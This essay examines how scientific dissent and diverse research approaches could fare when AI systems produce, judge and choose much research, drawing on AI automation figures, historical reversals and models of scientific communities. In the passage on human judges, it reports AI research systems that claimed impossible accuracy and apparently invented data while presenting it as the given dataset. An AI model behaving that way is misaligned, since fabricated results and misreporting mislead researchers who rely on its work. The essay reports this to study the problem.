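# Dissent and Diverse Research Approaches in a Science Dominated by AI

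## What would it mean for AI to dominate science, and why would dissent matter then?

Scientific dissent is publicly stated disagreement with a consensus, backed by reasons or evidence. A consensus is a view that most qualified researchers in a field treat as settled. Scientists rely on consensus because nobody can re-test everything, and they rely on dissent to catch the cases where the consensus is wrong. They also depend on a variety of research approaches. If a few researchers keep working on approaches that their colleagues think unpromising, the field has alternatives when the favoured approach fails.

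Dissent often accompanies heterodox research, which starts from assumptions or methods that most of a field rejects, but either can occur without the other. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers then considered impossible for a periodic crystal. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that Shechtman's colleagues were hostile to the finding for several years and that he received a Nobel Prize for it 29 years later. He dissented on the basis of observations made with an ordinary instrument. Conversely, a laboratory can do heterodox research without dissenting if it tests an assumption that everyone else rejects and reports that everyone else was right.

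Dissent and diverse research approaches both developed among human researchers. AI systems now analyse data, draft papers, sometimes grade the results and, in some research groups, write much of the code. AI-led science means research in which AI systems produce most of the work, review most of it or choose most of the projects, whatever role humans keep. AI systems could dominate one of these activities without dominating the others, and each would affect dissenters differently.

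If AI systems produce most results but humans still judge them, a dissenter faces a very large machine-written literature but can appeal to human editors and funders. If AI systems also review papers or rank grant applications, the dissenter needs approval from systems whose judgments may reflect the disputed view. If they also choose what to study, an objection can be dropped without anyone rejecting it, because nobody schedules the experiment that would test it.

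### How much research AI systems produce

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the GPT and Claude models. These figures are self-reported and cover the companies' own AI research, a field about as favourable to AI as any.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can finish clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, an agent being an AI system that uses tools to work through tasks of many steps. This ratio is based on running time, so it is a poor measure of output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is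 Here* interprets it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary, and it found that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one intervention.

Anthropic has tried to measure this share with its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 performs large portions of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.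 More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. AI therefore already produces most of Anthropic's research if work at AL3 counts, but about a quarter if the threshold is AL4, and neither threshold is obviously right.

The only outside check, a partial one, comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but calls that number very uncertain. These figures measure speed, and a company can speed up a great deal while people still direct the work. Anthropic's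 researchers told METR that AI advances their work mainly by assisting them, and only to a lesser degree through fully autonomous contributions.

In informal polls on the company's internal chat, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup can differ from the company's. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized the sample size and framing of a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report.

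Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that full disclosure would show others how to go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed on some points. According to the same article, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had some reason to make its progress look fast.

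Researchers' use of AI is much more uneven outside the AI companies. Anthropic sorted 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026 by discipline and task, according to *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the research sessions on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Researchers in medicine and the laboratory sciences used the models much less. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of the 1,260 social scientists who answered a survey in February and March had tried a chatbot in their research, but only 20% had adopted a coding agent.

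There is evidence that AI systems can also succeed outside computing. In August, Anthropic had Claude models design small proteins to bind to chosen targets, and eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports hits on 14 of 15 targets. The result is impressive, though it again comes from the company that sells the model.

### How much they judge

AI judgment is harder to count, partly because the other numbers depend on it. To build its index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records and chat messages. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation level, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. The 26% figure is therefore an AI system's assessment of AI work. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and the lack of a standard method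 across laboratories, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI's success rates also come from an AI classifier.

Oversight of the agents shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The system looks for dangerous behaviour and does not assess whether research results are true, so it is only an analogy for peer review. But it illustrates that when agents produce more than people can read, people see only what a filter passes on to them.

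Human reviewers are struggling to keep up with AI output at both laboratories and journals. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) observe that AI-generated manuscripts are outpacing human systems of evaluation. AI could do the reviewing as well, but they warn that naive use of AI to assess papers and grants would reward proposals for resembling past work. Their warning carries some weight because they built a multi-agent research system themselves and want more of them.

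Human judges are no guarantee, either. In 2025, reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of four papers written, with varying human input, by a system named Carl. The reviewers did not know that the author was a machine. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports this case and a test by Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues. They gave two other research systems a dataset they had deliberately mixed with noise, which made perfect accuracy impossible. One system reported 95% and sometimes 100% accuracy. Both seem at times to have invented data and then written up the analysis as if they had used the dataset they were given.

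These are systems of 2025, and later ones may well do better. A harder problem is that judges often lack the materials to find out. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (*Autonomous Research Agents*, 2026) examined 24 runnable research systems, mostly in computing. Of these, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems were described as closing the whole loop from hypothesis to test and back. In seven of those, the loop was a mechanical re-run. In another, the evidence was the developers' own word, and the only one with external validation predates agents built on large language models. Coders agreed less about how autonomous the systems were than about which files had been released, so the count of nine is less reliable than the 83%.

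How much this matters varies by field. Bisht and colleagues point out that in mathematics a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, accepts or rejects a proof within seconds. In materials science a calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, while trying to synthesize the material can take months and produce results that still need interpretation. An AI system's opinion therefore carries much more weight in fields that have no quick way to check it.

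### Who chooses the questions

Choice is the least automated of the three. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning remains a very small fraction of what its agents write. Anthropic's figures on scientists in general show a similar pattern. Generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for 4.2% of research sessions with Claude and 2.1% of those with Claude Code, compared with about 7.1% of researchers' working time.

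Even in the best-known successes of AI in science, such as an AI-proposed drug candidate for a form of macular degeneration, human researchers specified the problem, provided the dataset and defined success. Bisht and colleagues argue that this division of labour follows from how developers build the systems, so more computing power alone will not remove it. This is a strong claim from a position paper, and some evidence counts against it. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the best model's pick for the next step in a research session beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

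Picking the next step is a smaller decision than picking the problem, which the same summary still lists as a human strength, along with knowing when an approach is a dead end. But a researcher who takes the model's suggestion at every step of a project may end up with a research direction that no person chose. AI can also influence which topics researchers choose, because they drift towards problems that have plenty of data and suit the tool. The range of topics they study may already be narrowing.

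### One laboratory against five systems

Suppose that a drug relieves a chronic inflammation of the gut, and that the five leading AI systems agree that it works by blocking a particular receptor. AI systems have written most of the recent papers on the drug, and hardly any physicians could follow the simulations behind the claim without asking one of the five to explain them. An AI consensus is a scientific claim like this one, on which the leading AI systems agree and which most people can check only through AI systems. Now suppose that one laboratory disagrees, because its researchers gave the drug to mice bred without the receptor and the mice still recovered.

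Whether the laboratory is likely to be right depends less on the number of systems than on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two candidate mechanisms are equally plausible at the outset, and each system picks the right one four times in five. If the five systems reach their answers independently, their agreement makes the receptor story 1,024 times likelier than its rival (four multiplied by itself five times). If they all learned from the same papers and make the same mistakes, their agreement is no better evidence than one system's answer, and the odds are only four to one. Now suppose the result in mice is ten times likelier if the laboratory is right. That would still leave odds of about 100 to one for the receptor story if the systems were independent, but would shift the odds to five to two in the laboratory's favour if they shared the same mistakes.

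A real case would fall somewhere in between, and nobody in this story knows where. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers to generate hypotheses in two natural sciences, the answers were similar in meaning. Models can make similar guesses without sharing errors, but the similarity is a reason not to assume by default that the five are independent.

The laboratory might be wrong for a mundane reason, such as a drug that hits two targets or a mistake in breeding. It might also be run by a crank, or have taken money from a firm that sells a competing drug and wants doubt to persist for a few years. Outsiders can find these possibilities hard to tell apart.

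A follow-up study needs a grant, and if AI systems rank the applications, they will already favor the opposite conclusion. A funder can pay for the next experiment without sharing the laboratory's conclusion, because pursuing an idea means spending time and money on it, whereas accepting it means treating it as established and building on it. It is unclear whether an automated ranking would reflect that difference.

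Dissent can serve truth by exposing an error, understanding by making the majority explain why it is right, or public legitimacy by showing patients that somebody answered the objection before their doctors acted on the claim. Each of these requires someone to engage with the mouse result. A busy clinician who hears of the paper will probably ask one of the five systems how much weight to give it, and may get back the receptor explanation with a line about an outlying finding in mice.

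## How have minority research programmes overturned a scientific consensus?

Scientists have dismissed many results like the one in the mice, and a few of them later changed a whole field. Four of the best-known reversals concern continental drift, the cause of peptic ulcers, quasicrystals and neural networks. Their histories are more complicated than the popular accounts, which tend to feature a lone genius and a closed-minded establishment. People still draw on those accounts when they argue about how much dissent science needs.

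### Continental drift

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist who had been reading geology seriously for about four months, told a meeting in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Hardly any geologists believed that continents could move sideways. Many explained the presence of the same fossils on both sides of an ocean by supposing that land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk.

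Wegener had a good argument against land bridges. Surveyors had found that continents float on denser material, so a land bridge light enough to stand above the sea could not sink to the ocean floor. He also had matching coastlines and fossils, and traces of ancient ice sheets across the southern continents, which made sense if those continents had once lain together near the pole. But his date for Greenland's break from Europe was at least a hundred times too recent, so he predicted that the gap was widening by about two metres a year. Plates move a few centimetres a year, and an international programme of longitude measurements from 1925 to 1933 found no significant movement.

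In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes finds three reasons for American hostility to Alfred Wegener's theory. Wegener seemed to have started with a theory and then looked for evidence, which went against American ideas of good method. Drift also conflicted with a model of how the crust floats that had predicted gravity measurements across the country very precisely. And it threatened the principle that geologists can use the present to interpret the past. Oreskes calls the usual explanation, that Wegener had no mechanism, false. Scientists debated possible mechanisms at length, and the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed one close to the modern account, in which heat-driven currents in the mantle carry the continents along. In 1933 two American geologists offered an alternative to drift, narrow land links that had risen and sunk again. The idea was popular,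 although the only evidence for these links was the fossils they were meant to explain.

Philosophers disagree about how reasonably geologists responded to continental drift. Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argued in 2012 that drift was worth pursuing in the early twentieth century and that it was irrational to dismiss it as a research topic. In 2020 they also argued that geologists had good grounds for not accepting it, because the physics of the time made Wegener's version implausible. These positions are compatible, since a geologist could have tested drift without believing it. Pellegrini, who approaches the episode from the social studies of science, objects that Weber and Šešelja infer scientists' motives from the merits of the theories. He points to a survey of geologists in the 1960s and 1970s, in which acceptance of the new theory had little to do with how much of the literature they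 had read. This finding casts doubt on the view that evidence alone changed minds, but many geologists may have sensibly relied on colleagues who worked on the problem.

Continental drift survived because it had supporters in places where the majority had less influence. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes that few North American geologists had research interests in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the evidence was. Reginald Daly, a Harvard professor who favoured drift, persuaded the Carnegie Institution to pay for the South African geologist Alexander du Toit's 1923 comparison of South American and African rocks.

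New instruments and data reopened the question of whether continents move. In the 1950s British physicists measuring the magnetism of old rocks found evidence that they had. The American geologist Harry Hess then proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, a spreading floor should carry parallel stripes of opposite magnetism. *Nature* turned down a paper by the Canadian Lawrence Morley that made this prediction, then published the same idea from Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in September 1963. The US Navy had paid for magnetic surveys of the sea floor for military purposes, and by 1966 the stripes in those data had confirmed the prediction.

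### Peptic ulcers

In the standard account, two theories of ulcers competed until 1954, one blaming stomach acid and the other bacteria. Then Eddy Palmer, an eminent American gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining. He had used a stain that does not show them, but his reputation led most researchers to drop the bacterial theory for decades. Philosophers have based formal models of scientific communities on this story. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, retell it to argue for diverse teams of AI agents, and add that small pockets of dissent kept the bacterial theory alive.

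In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) tested the claim that Palmer's study ended research into bacterial causes of ulcers. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before the study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, three of them in passing, while 145 contained the string "acid". Palmer's study could hardly have ended research that almost nobody was pursuing. However, the search covered only one database and one language, so it could have missed an active group elsewhere.

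Researchers had understandable reasons for giving up on the bacterial theory of ulcers. Edward Rosenow, its best-known advocate, blamed streptococci that he thought spread from infected teeth and tonsils. Other researchers could not replicate his results, and he treated patients by removing the supposed sources of infection. Meanwhile, surgeons found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers. Still, a small 1940 study, which Palmer cited, had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned about the stain he later used. Šešelja and Straßer conclude in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the theory still deserved pursuit in the 1950s.

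New research revived the bacterial theory of ulcers, and there is little sign that a surviving minority had kept it going. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples. Barry Marshall, a trainee who needed a research project, joined him in 1981. Flexible endoscopes had by then made fresh samples routine, and microbiologists had recently learned to grow similar bacteria. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, but he developed an inflamed stomach and no ulcer, so his experiment could not settle whether they caused ulcers. Clinical trials settled it by showing that ulcers rarely returned once antibiotics had cleared the infection. *The Lancet* published the pair's first letters in 1983, and a US government panel recommended antibiotics in 1994. That was a long wait for patients, but not an unusual delay for a claim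 that needed trials with long follow-up.

### Quasicrystals

Shechtman's five-fold pattern seemed impossible because crystallographers combined a correct theorem about structures that repeat at regular intervals with the wrong assumption that only such structures can produce sharp diffraction spots. Atoms in an orderly arrangement that never exactly repeats can produce them too.

Crystallographers also had a sensible alternative explanation, because several ordinary crystals can grow together at angles and appear to have a forbidden symmetry. Shechtman had checked for this and ruled it out, but Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, defended versions of the explanation until he died in 1994.

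Shechtman made the observation at the US National Bureau of Standards while on leave from the Technion in Israel, so he had a job to return to when the head of his research group asked him to leave the group. One journal rejected his first paper in 1984. *Physical Review Letters* published another version later that year, with the respected materials scientist John Cahn among the co-authors. Within weeks, two theorists published a model of a structure that would produce such a pattern. By 1987 other laboratories had grown samples large enough for X-ray diffraction, the method crystallographers trusted most, and most of the opposition faded. Serious resistance lasted about five years, far less than his wait for the Nobel Prize.

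Bisht and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the literature would probably have discarded Shechtman's finding. This is a guess, and many human experts did discard the finding.

### Neural networks

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Because they are a method, the dispute was about whether they were worth working on. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured other approaches to AI, proved in *Perceptrons* that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot compute some simple functions. They also guessed that adding layers would not help much. Research shrank but never stopped, despite the legend that the proof killed the field. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, found that researchers already knew that extra layers would get around the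 limits but lacked a good way to train them.

A training method that became popular in 1986 brought neural networks back into fashion for a few years. In the 1990s most machine-learning researchers moved to other techniques, which did as well or better on the small datasets available and came with mathematical guarantees. This was a reasonable choice, although neural networks had at least one commercial success, a Bell Labs system that read millions of cheques a day. A few groups kept working on neural networks, supported by university posts and modest grants. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto.

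The 2012 ImageNet competition ended the argument over neural networks. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. Hinton and two of his students trained a network on 1.2 million labelled images, using two graphics chips made for video games. It got 15.3% wrong, while the next-best team got 26.2% wrong. Neither the image set nor the chips existed in the mid-1990s, so no experiment then could have shown that the minority was right.

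### Minorities that were wrong

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, in a jar of heavy water with a palladium electrode. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment found neither the extra heat nor the expected radiation. Cold fusion still had many of the things that kept the successful minorities going, including its own conferences and support from the state of Utah, the Japanese government and a Toyota-funded laboratory. From 2015 Google paid a team of about 30 researchers to try again, and in 2019 the team reported in *Nature* that it had found no evidence of the effect.

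Peter Duesberg was a Berkeley virologist and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences when he began arguing in 1987 that HIV is harmless and that drug use causes AIDS. A 1995 study of British patients with severe haemophilia tested this claim about as directly as an observational study could. Death rates rose steeply among those whose treatment had infected them with HIV and stayed flat among the rest. In 2000 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, nevertheless put Duesberg on an advisory panel. Harvard researchers later estimated that the government's delay in providing HIV drugs led to more than 330,000 deaths.

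Few outsiders could have distinguished these dissenters from Wegener at the outset. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes a 1922 review by the geologist Philip Lake, who complained that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". Lake was right that Wegener argued like an advocate. A dissenter can also be a defender of the old consensus. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* describes how the astronomer Harold Jeffreys kept rejecting plate tectonics on mathematical grounds while the evidence for it mounted.

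Stories of vindicated dissenters suffer from survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from cases that passed a filter. Suppose that a century produces 1,000 minority programmes, of which 20 are right. Half of the programmes get a grant, regardless of merit, and only those can ever prove their case. Historians would then record ten successes, all with grants. But 490 funded programmes would have failed, and ten correct ideas without grants would have disappeared unnoticed. A grant was necessary for success, but funded programmes were no more likely to be right than unfunded ones.

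The numbers are invented because nobody seems to have real ones. Radomski and colleagues call wrongly abandoned hypotheses "quite rare" and name Mendel's genetics, continental drift and bacterial ulcers as the most prominent. But historians can only count the good ideas that somebody later revived. Failures are undercounted too, since most never became as famous as cold fusion. It is also unclear how to score Wegener, who was right that continents move but wrong about when and how fast, or Rosenow, who was right only that bacteria were involved.

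The closest available figure is for how often a consensus fails when tested. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues examined ten years of articles in a leading medical journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 40% found it no better than a lesser alternative. Researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, so the rate for medicine as a whole is probably lower. The failure of a standard treatment also does not show that any particular critic's theory is right.

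### What the successful minorities had, and whether AI-led science would provide it

The successful minorities all had an income that did not depend on the majority's agreement. Daly had his chair at Harvard, Warren had his hospital job and Shechtman had his post at the Technion. Human dissenters in AI-led science could keep such posts, but a post protects them less if their research also needs computing power that a few companies control. An AI agent has no tenure and works on an unpopular idea only for as long as its operator pays. But a funder might be able to keep dozens of agents working on unfashionable ideas for years at low cost and without ruining anyone's career, which may be the best thing AI offers to dissent.

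The successful minorities also had evidence that most of their colleagues had not seen or ignored, such as African rocks or properly stained stomach samples. The published record that AI systems learn from leaves out most failed experiments and much practical laboratory knowledge. Singer and Garzino Demo hope that diverse teams of agents would keep alternatives alive. But Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, compared with 1.5% for the surrounding system of tools and roles. The study measured success, not variety, but it is a reason to doubt that giving copies of one model different roles would be enough to keep alternatives alive.

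AI systems can read more than human scientists can. A system that had read both the 1940 warning about stains and Palmer's paper could have spotted his mistake, which his colleagues apparently missed. It is less clear whether it would have questioned the consensus. Bisht and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which language models extended known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Newer models may do better.

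A dissenter whose paper is rejected also needs somewhere else to send it. Shechtman found a second journal, and other people published the idea in Morley's rejected paper. Rejected ideas can still be published because editors and reviewers differ in their judgments. If most journals screened submissions with similar AI models, a second journal would tend to repeat the first one's verdict, including any mistake.

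Finally, each minority won through a test its opponents trusted. In computing and mathematics, AI-led science could make such tests easier to run, because anyone with an agent could enter a public contest or check a proof. In medicine and geology, somebody has to pay for the trial or the survey, and the minority would face the same automated rankings as the laboratory with the mice. Vine and Matthews avoided this problem because the Navy had mapped the sea floor for reasons unrelated to continental drift. A research system that collected only the data needed to test its current hypotheses might never have recorded the magnetic stripes.

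## Why might a community learn more when its members disagree?

Historical cases cannot settle how much a community gains from disagreement, because historians cannot observe how the same community would have done with fewer dissenters. Philosophers have therefore built models of scientific communities in which they fix the right answer in advance and work out how often the community finds it. Disagreement in these models is simpler than public argument and means only that researchers hold different beliefs or use different methods.

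### Dividing researchers between methods

Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined that an experiment at noon on 23 April 1787 cut the support for the old theory of combustion from 0.51 to 0.49 and raised its rival's by the same amount. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, the whole profession would switch theories that afternoon, even though the evidence was almost balanced. Anyone in charge of the chemists would rather keep some working on each theory. Kitcher similarly thought geology was better off because du Toit kept working on continental drift, even if the physics of the time made that an unreasonable choice for du Toit himself.

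Kitcher's main example is a community of chemists who want the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess and build physical models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. But each person who joins a method helps less than the one before, so Kitcher supposed that a method with n people succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k sets how quickly the chance rises toward p as people join. He also assumed that at most one method can work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. The best number of people for the better method is then half the community plus ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k), where p₁ belongs to the better method and p₂ to the worse one.

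Suppose there are 20 chemists, X-rays have a p of 0.6, model-building has a p of 0.3, and k is 0.1. If all 20 use X-rays, the community has a 52% chance of finding the structure. If 13 use X-rays and seven build models, the chance is 59%. If there are seven chemists or fewer, they should all use X-rays. So a community can be large enough that it should split even if everyone agrees which method is better.

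It is hard to get anyone to choose the worse method, but Kitcher suggested that ambition might lead some scientists to do so. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 20 start on the better method, a chemist who switches to model-building raises her chance of the prize from 2.6% to 2.9%. A second chemist gains very slightly by following her, but a third would lose. The community settles with 18 chemists on the better method and two on model-building. Its chance of success is then 56%, which is higher than if everyone used the same method but lower than with the best split.

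In 2003 Michael Strevens defended the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that because a second discovery of the same thing adds little to what anyone knows, the custom steers researchers towards projects where their work adds the most.

Ambition is a poor way to spread researchers across methods when each method needs a critical mass. In an example using another of Kitcher's formulas, 100 researchers choose between two methods, which have a 60% and a 30% chance of success once at least 30 people work on them. The community has a 90% chance of success if each method has at least 30 people, but only 60% if everyone chooses the favourite. The first person to leave the favourite would cut her own chance of the prize from 0.6% to 0.1%, so nobody leaves, although eight people who moved together would each do slightly better than before. Kitcher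 concluded that some autocracy can help science, because a laboratory director can move a whole team to an unpopular method.

A company or funder that runs AI agents has much more power over who works on what than a laboratory director does, since it can move hundreds of agents with one instruction. It could come close to the all-powerful ruler whom Kitcher imagined assigning scientists to projects. But to divide the work well, the ruler has to consider how many people are already working on each method. An AI system that scored each proposal only on its own merits would send all 20 chemists to the X-ray machine.

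Kitcher and Strevens both assume that scientists know each method's prospects and how many colleagues have chosen it. The philosopher Michael Weisberg says on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon got qualitatively different behaviour after slightly weakening two key assumptions. They doubt that credit for being first can ensure the best division of labour. This seems a fair objection to the claim that science's reward system already divides labour well, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that a community can put too many people on its best idea because returns diminish.

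### When one bad run reaches everyone

In Kitcher's model, some researchers have to work on a method they think is inferior. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) showed that a community can stay divided even if everyone works on the method they think is best, as long as members have seen different evidence.

He used a "bandit" model, named after slot machines, which two economists had applied to learning among neighbours. In the model, doctors choose between an old treatment that succeeds 50% of the time and a new one with an unknown success rate. They can learn about the new treatment only by using it or by hearing from someone who has. Each doctor has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. She uses it if her credence is above 0.5 and otherwise uses the old one.

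Suppose the new treatment succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and a researcher called Ruth has a credence of 0.6 in the higher rate. She tries it on ten patients and it works for three. Each success is 1.5 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, and the reverse is true of each failure, so the three successes cancel three of the failures. The remaining four failures cut Ruth's odds on the higher rate from 1.5 to about 0.3. Her credence falls to about 0.23, so she stops testing.

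Ruth has reasoned correctly, but she may have been unlucky. If the treatment really works 60% of the time, the chance of three or fewer successes in ten is about 5%. Four successes would also have stopped her, and the chance of four or fewer is about 17%. The mistake is hard to undo because using the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, since a doctor who wrongly favours the new treatment keeps using it and sees it fail.

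Ruth now has three colleagues. Omar's confidence in the new treatment starts at 0.8, so he tests it too, and it works for five of his ten patients. That result favours neither rate. Lena and Paul start at 0.4, so they use the old treatment. If all four see every result, Ruth's bad run lowers Omar's confidence below 0.5 as well. Nobody then tests the new treatment, so the community abandons it permanently.

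Suppose instead that the four sit in a ring and see only their neighbours' results, with Ruth and Omar on opposite sides. Omar never sees Ruth's result, so he keeps testing. Say the treatment then works for six in ten patients, as it should on average. After three more rounds, Omar's results have brought Lena and Paul up to 0.6, and they start testing too. A round later, their results have brought Ruth back to where she began.

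| Researcher | Starting credence | After round 1, everyone sees everything | After round 1, ring | After round 5, ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Omar | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |
| Lena and Paul | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Sharing was harmful here only because Omar's own result was mediocre. If the treatment had worked for six of his ten patients, he would have ended the first round at 0.64 even with full sharing, and he would have kept testing.

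Zollman simulated communities of this kind, with 10,000 runs for each network. The ring found the better treatment more often than a network in which everyone saw everyone else's results, but it took much longer. A ring with one extra member whose results everybody could see fell in between. He then tried every possible network of three to six people, and again the communities with fewer connections were more reliable but slower.

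In a later version of the model, Zollman found that stubbornness also helps. Researchers who start with extreme beliefs keep testing a theory after a run of bad results, even if they see all the evidence. But when he combined stubborn researchers with sparse connections, they never agreed, so the community failed to settle on the truth. He concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough for rival theories to be tested and then ends in agreement. His example, the standard story of peptic ulcers, is a poor one because hardly anyone was studying bacteria as a cause when Palmer's study appeared.

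The model also suggests that identical opinions can be a problem even when researchers don't communicate. If Ruth and her colleagues had all started at 0.45, none of them would ever have tried the treatment. Human researchers rarely have identical opinions, but several AI systems that learned from the same papers might come close. If those systems chose the experiments, a slightly unfavourable shared opinion could be enough to keep an idea from ever being tested.

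### How fragile the benefit is

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of parameter values. Originally, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the sparse ring network's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Zollman had claimed that sparse networks would come out ahead whatever the difference between the treatments. Rosenstock and colleagues never found denser networks doing better, but over most of the range they found no detectable difference.

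The benefit shrinks because researchers don't need to be isolated when the evidence is good. In 1,000 trials, luck typically moves the observed success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the difference that Zollman's researchers were trying to detect. Misleading results are therefore common, and it helps to limit their spread. If the treatments' success rates differ more, or more people are testing them, a community that shares everything nearly always gets the answer right. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, full sharing led to the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but full sharing took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977.

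Ruth's bad luck is realistic, but it would seldom mislead a whole group. Ten trials of a treatment that is ten points better are about as informative as 1,000 trials of one that is a single point better, so a group of ten doctors in her position would probably lose less than two percentage points of reliability by sharing everything.

When two treatments are hard to tell apart because they are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little damage. But when the difficulty is that each trial is slow and expensive, as with many surgical procedures, the community could lose a valuable treatment. Zollman's effect deserves more attention in the second case, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that it grows as the number of trials per round falls.

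Even then, withholding evidence is an odd way to deal with having too little of it. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer more stubborn or exploratory researchers, who keep testing both options, and stricter standards for how much data a field needs before it drops a theory. These measures keep the alternatives under consideration and let everyone use all the evidence. Well-connected communities also did better in one model when some members were simply trying to push their own view, and in another when researchers often tried the option they thought worse. The benefit of transient diversity held up in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discussed, so it is better supported than the idea that scientists should communicate less.

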